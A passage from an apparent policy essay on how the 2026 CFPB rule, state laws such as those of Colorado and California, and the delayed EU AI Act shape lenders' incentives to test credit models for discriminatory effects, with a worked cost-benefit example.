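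Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that under the new rule, lenders will face claims only where evidence such as emails shows intentional bias. This standard fits cases like Becker's prejudiced loan officer, but not the harm that most worries critics of the profit objective, in which a model widens a gap without anyone intending it.

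The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the ban now covers words and images but not, by themselves, decisions about where to open branches or advertise. A lender would not violate the ban just because a platform's bidding led its advertisements to reach mostly white people.

Two lawsuits ask courts to overturn it. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington in May 2026. The National Urban League and its partner filed the second in Massachusetts in October, which Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes as widening an "ongoing legal battle". Borrowers can also ask a judge to reject the bureau's reading of the statute, because courts have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation since 2024.

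### State laws and the remaining federal law

Mortgages are still subject to the Fair Housing Act, which allows disparate impact claims under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which takes the industry's side, expects the new rule to matter most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some business credit. It argues that lenders can now use advanced models "with greater confidence", but warns that much of the legal risk has moved to the states.

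New Jersey regulations expressly apply disparate impact to lending, housing and jobs. Massachusetts, California, New York and Illinois also have strong laws. In July 2025, after the President's order, the lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its student loans. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model had used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which counted against Black and Hispanic applicants, and that the company had failed to test for such effects.

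Colorado's 2024 AI law put obligations on developers to protect consumers from "algorithmic discrimination", according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). The state repealed and replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and relies mostly on the kind of procedures Narayanan favours. A company must tell people when it uses an automated system to help make an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role, and to tell the person how to request human review. People can also correct wrong facts, though *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that they cannot correct the score itself.

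Enforcement may be weak. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that individuals cannot sue under the new law and that until 2030 companies usually have 60 days to fix a violation. However, when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws, developers and the companies that use their systems will share liability according to fault. The attorney general has said he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Even so, the US Chamber of Commerce wants at least another year, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). Crenshaw names human review as one of the duties with the greatest impact, which fits Narayanan's claim that companies resist procedures that need staff.

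California's rules start on the same day. They cover only larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only systems that decide without meaningful human involvement. These businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for tools that only assess whether someone can do a job or a course, if the tools work and do not unlawfully discriminate. Unlike New York City's audits, this exception gives vendors a reason to prove that their tools are valid.

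### The European Union

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people loans and software that sorts job applications among the high-risk uses. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, design the systems so that people can oversee them, and check their data, including for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

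These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year. Those for hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, on 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason. A company that follows these standards can presume that it complies, but by October only one, on quality management, had appeared.

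Mills (2026) says in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties themselves have not changed. Raposo (2026) criticises the delay in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the delay only postpones that problem.

European companies already have some reason to look for group differences. EU law forbids indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact, by sex or ethnic origin in employment and in access to goods and services. EU data protection law also lets people contest some fully automated decisions, and in 2023 the EU's highest court applied this to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. But a person who suspects discrimination usually cannot see how a model treats other people. The records that the AI Act requires could help regulators check this, so the delay makes the existing law harder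 to enforce.

### The reason to look for a fairer model

A lender weighs the cost of searching for a fairer model against what it expects to save. Suppose a search costs 10, losing a disparate impact case costs 400, and the fairer model is just as profitable. The lender's only financial reason to search is then to avoid losing a case, so the search pays if it lowers the chance of losing by more than 2.5 percentage points. If the new rule cuts that chance from 5% to 1%, a search can lower it by at most 1 point and no longer pays. Meeting the 80 percent rule in the original example cost 90 in lost profit, which would pay only if it lowered the chance of losing by more than 22.5 points.

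State law may keep the risk high enough. A lender that uses one model nationwide has to satisfy the strictest states it lends in, which also benefits borrowers elsewhere. The lender could build a separate model for those states, but it would then have to pay for two.

The new Regulation B may even make searching for a fairer model riskier. It still forbids neutral criteria that stand in for a protected trait if the lender uses them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people. A lender that chose a model because it gave more loans to group B might therefore face a claim from someone in group A. If the lender found such a model but kept its old one, its records could help someone in group B argue that it meant to discriminate, whereas a lender that never compared the groups would have no such records.

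Even if the lawsuits succeed, they would not restore the old incentive for the period already past. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A cautious lender might still search, because the protection does not cover state law and a future government could bring back the effects test.

The remaining motive is commercial. In the plaintiffs' announcement, Rouzer cites an estimate that financial institutions would take in another $2 billion a year if Black customers had the same access to their products as white customers. This is close to Becker's argument, but higher revenue does not necessarily mean higher profit. If the lender with three equally profitable models switched from the one that gave group B 15 loans to the one that gave it 45, its expected income from repaid loans would rise from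 about 713 to about 983. Defaults would also rise, and its profit would stay at 375.
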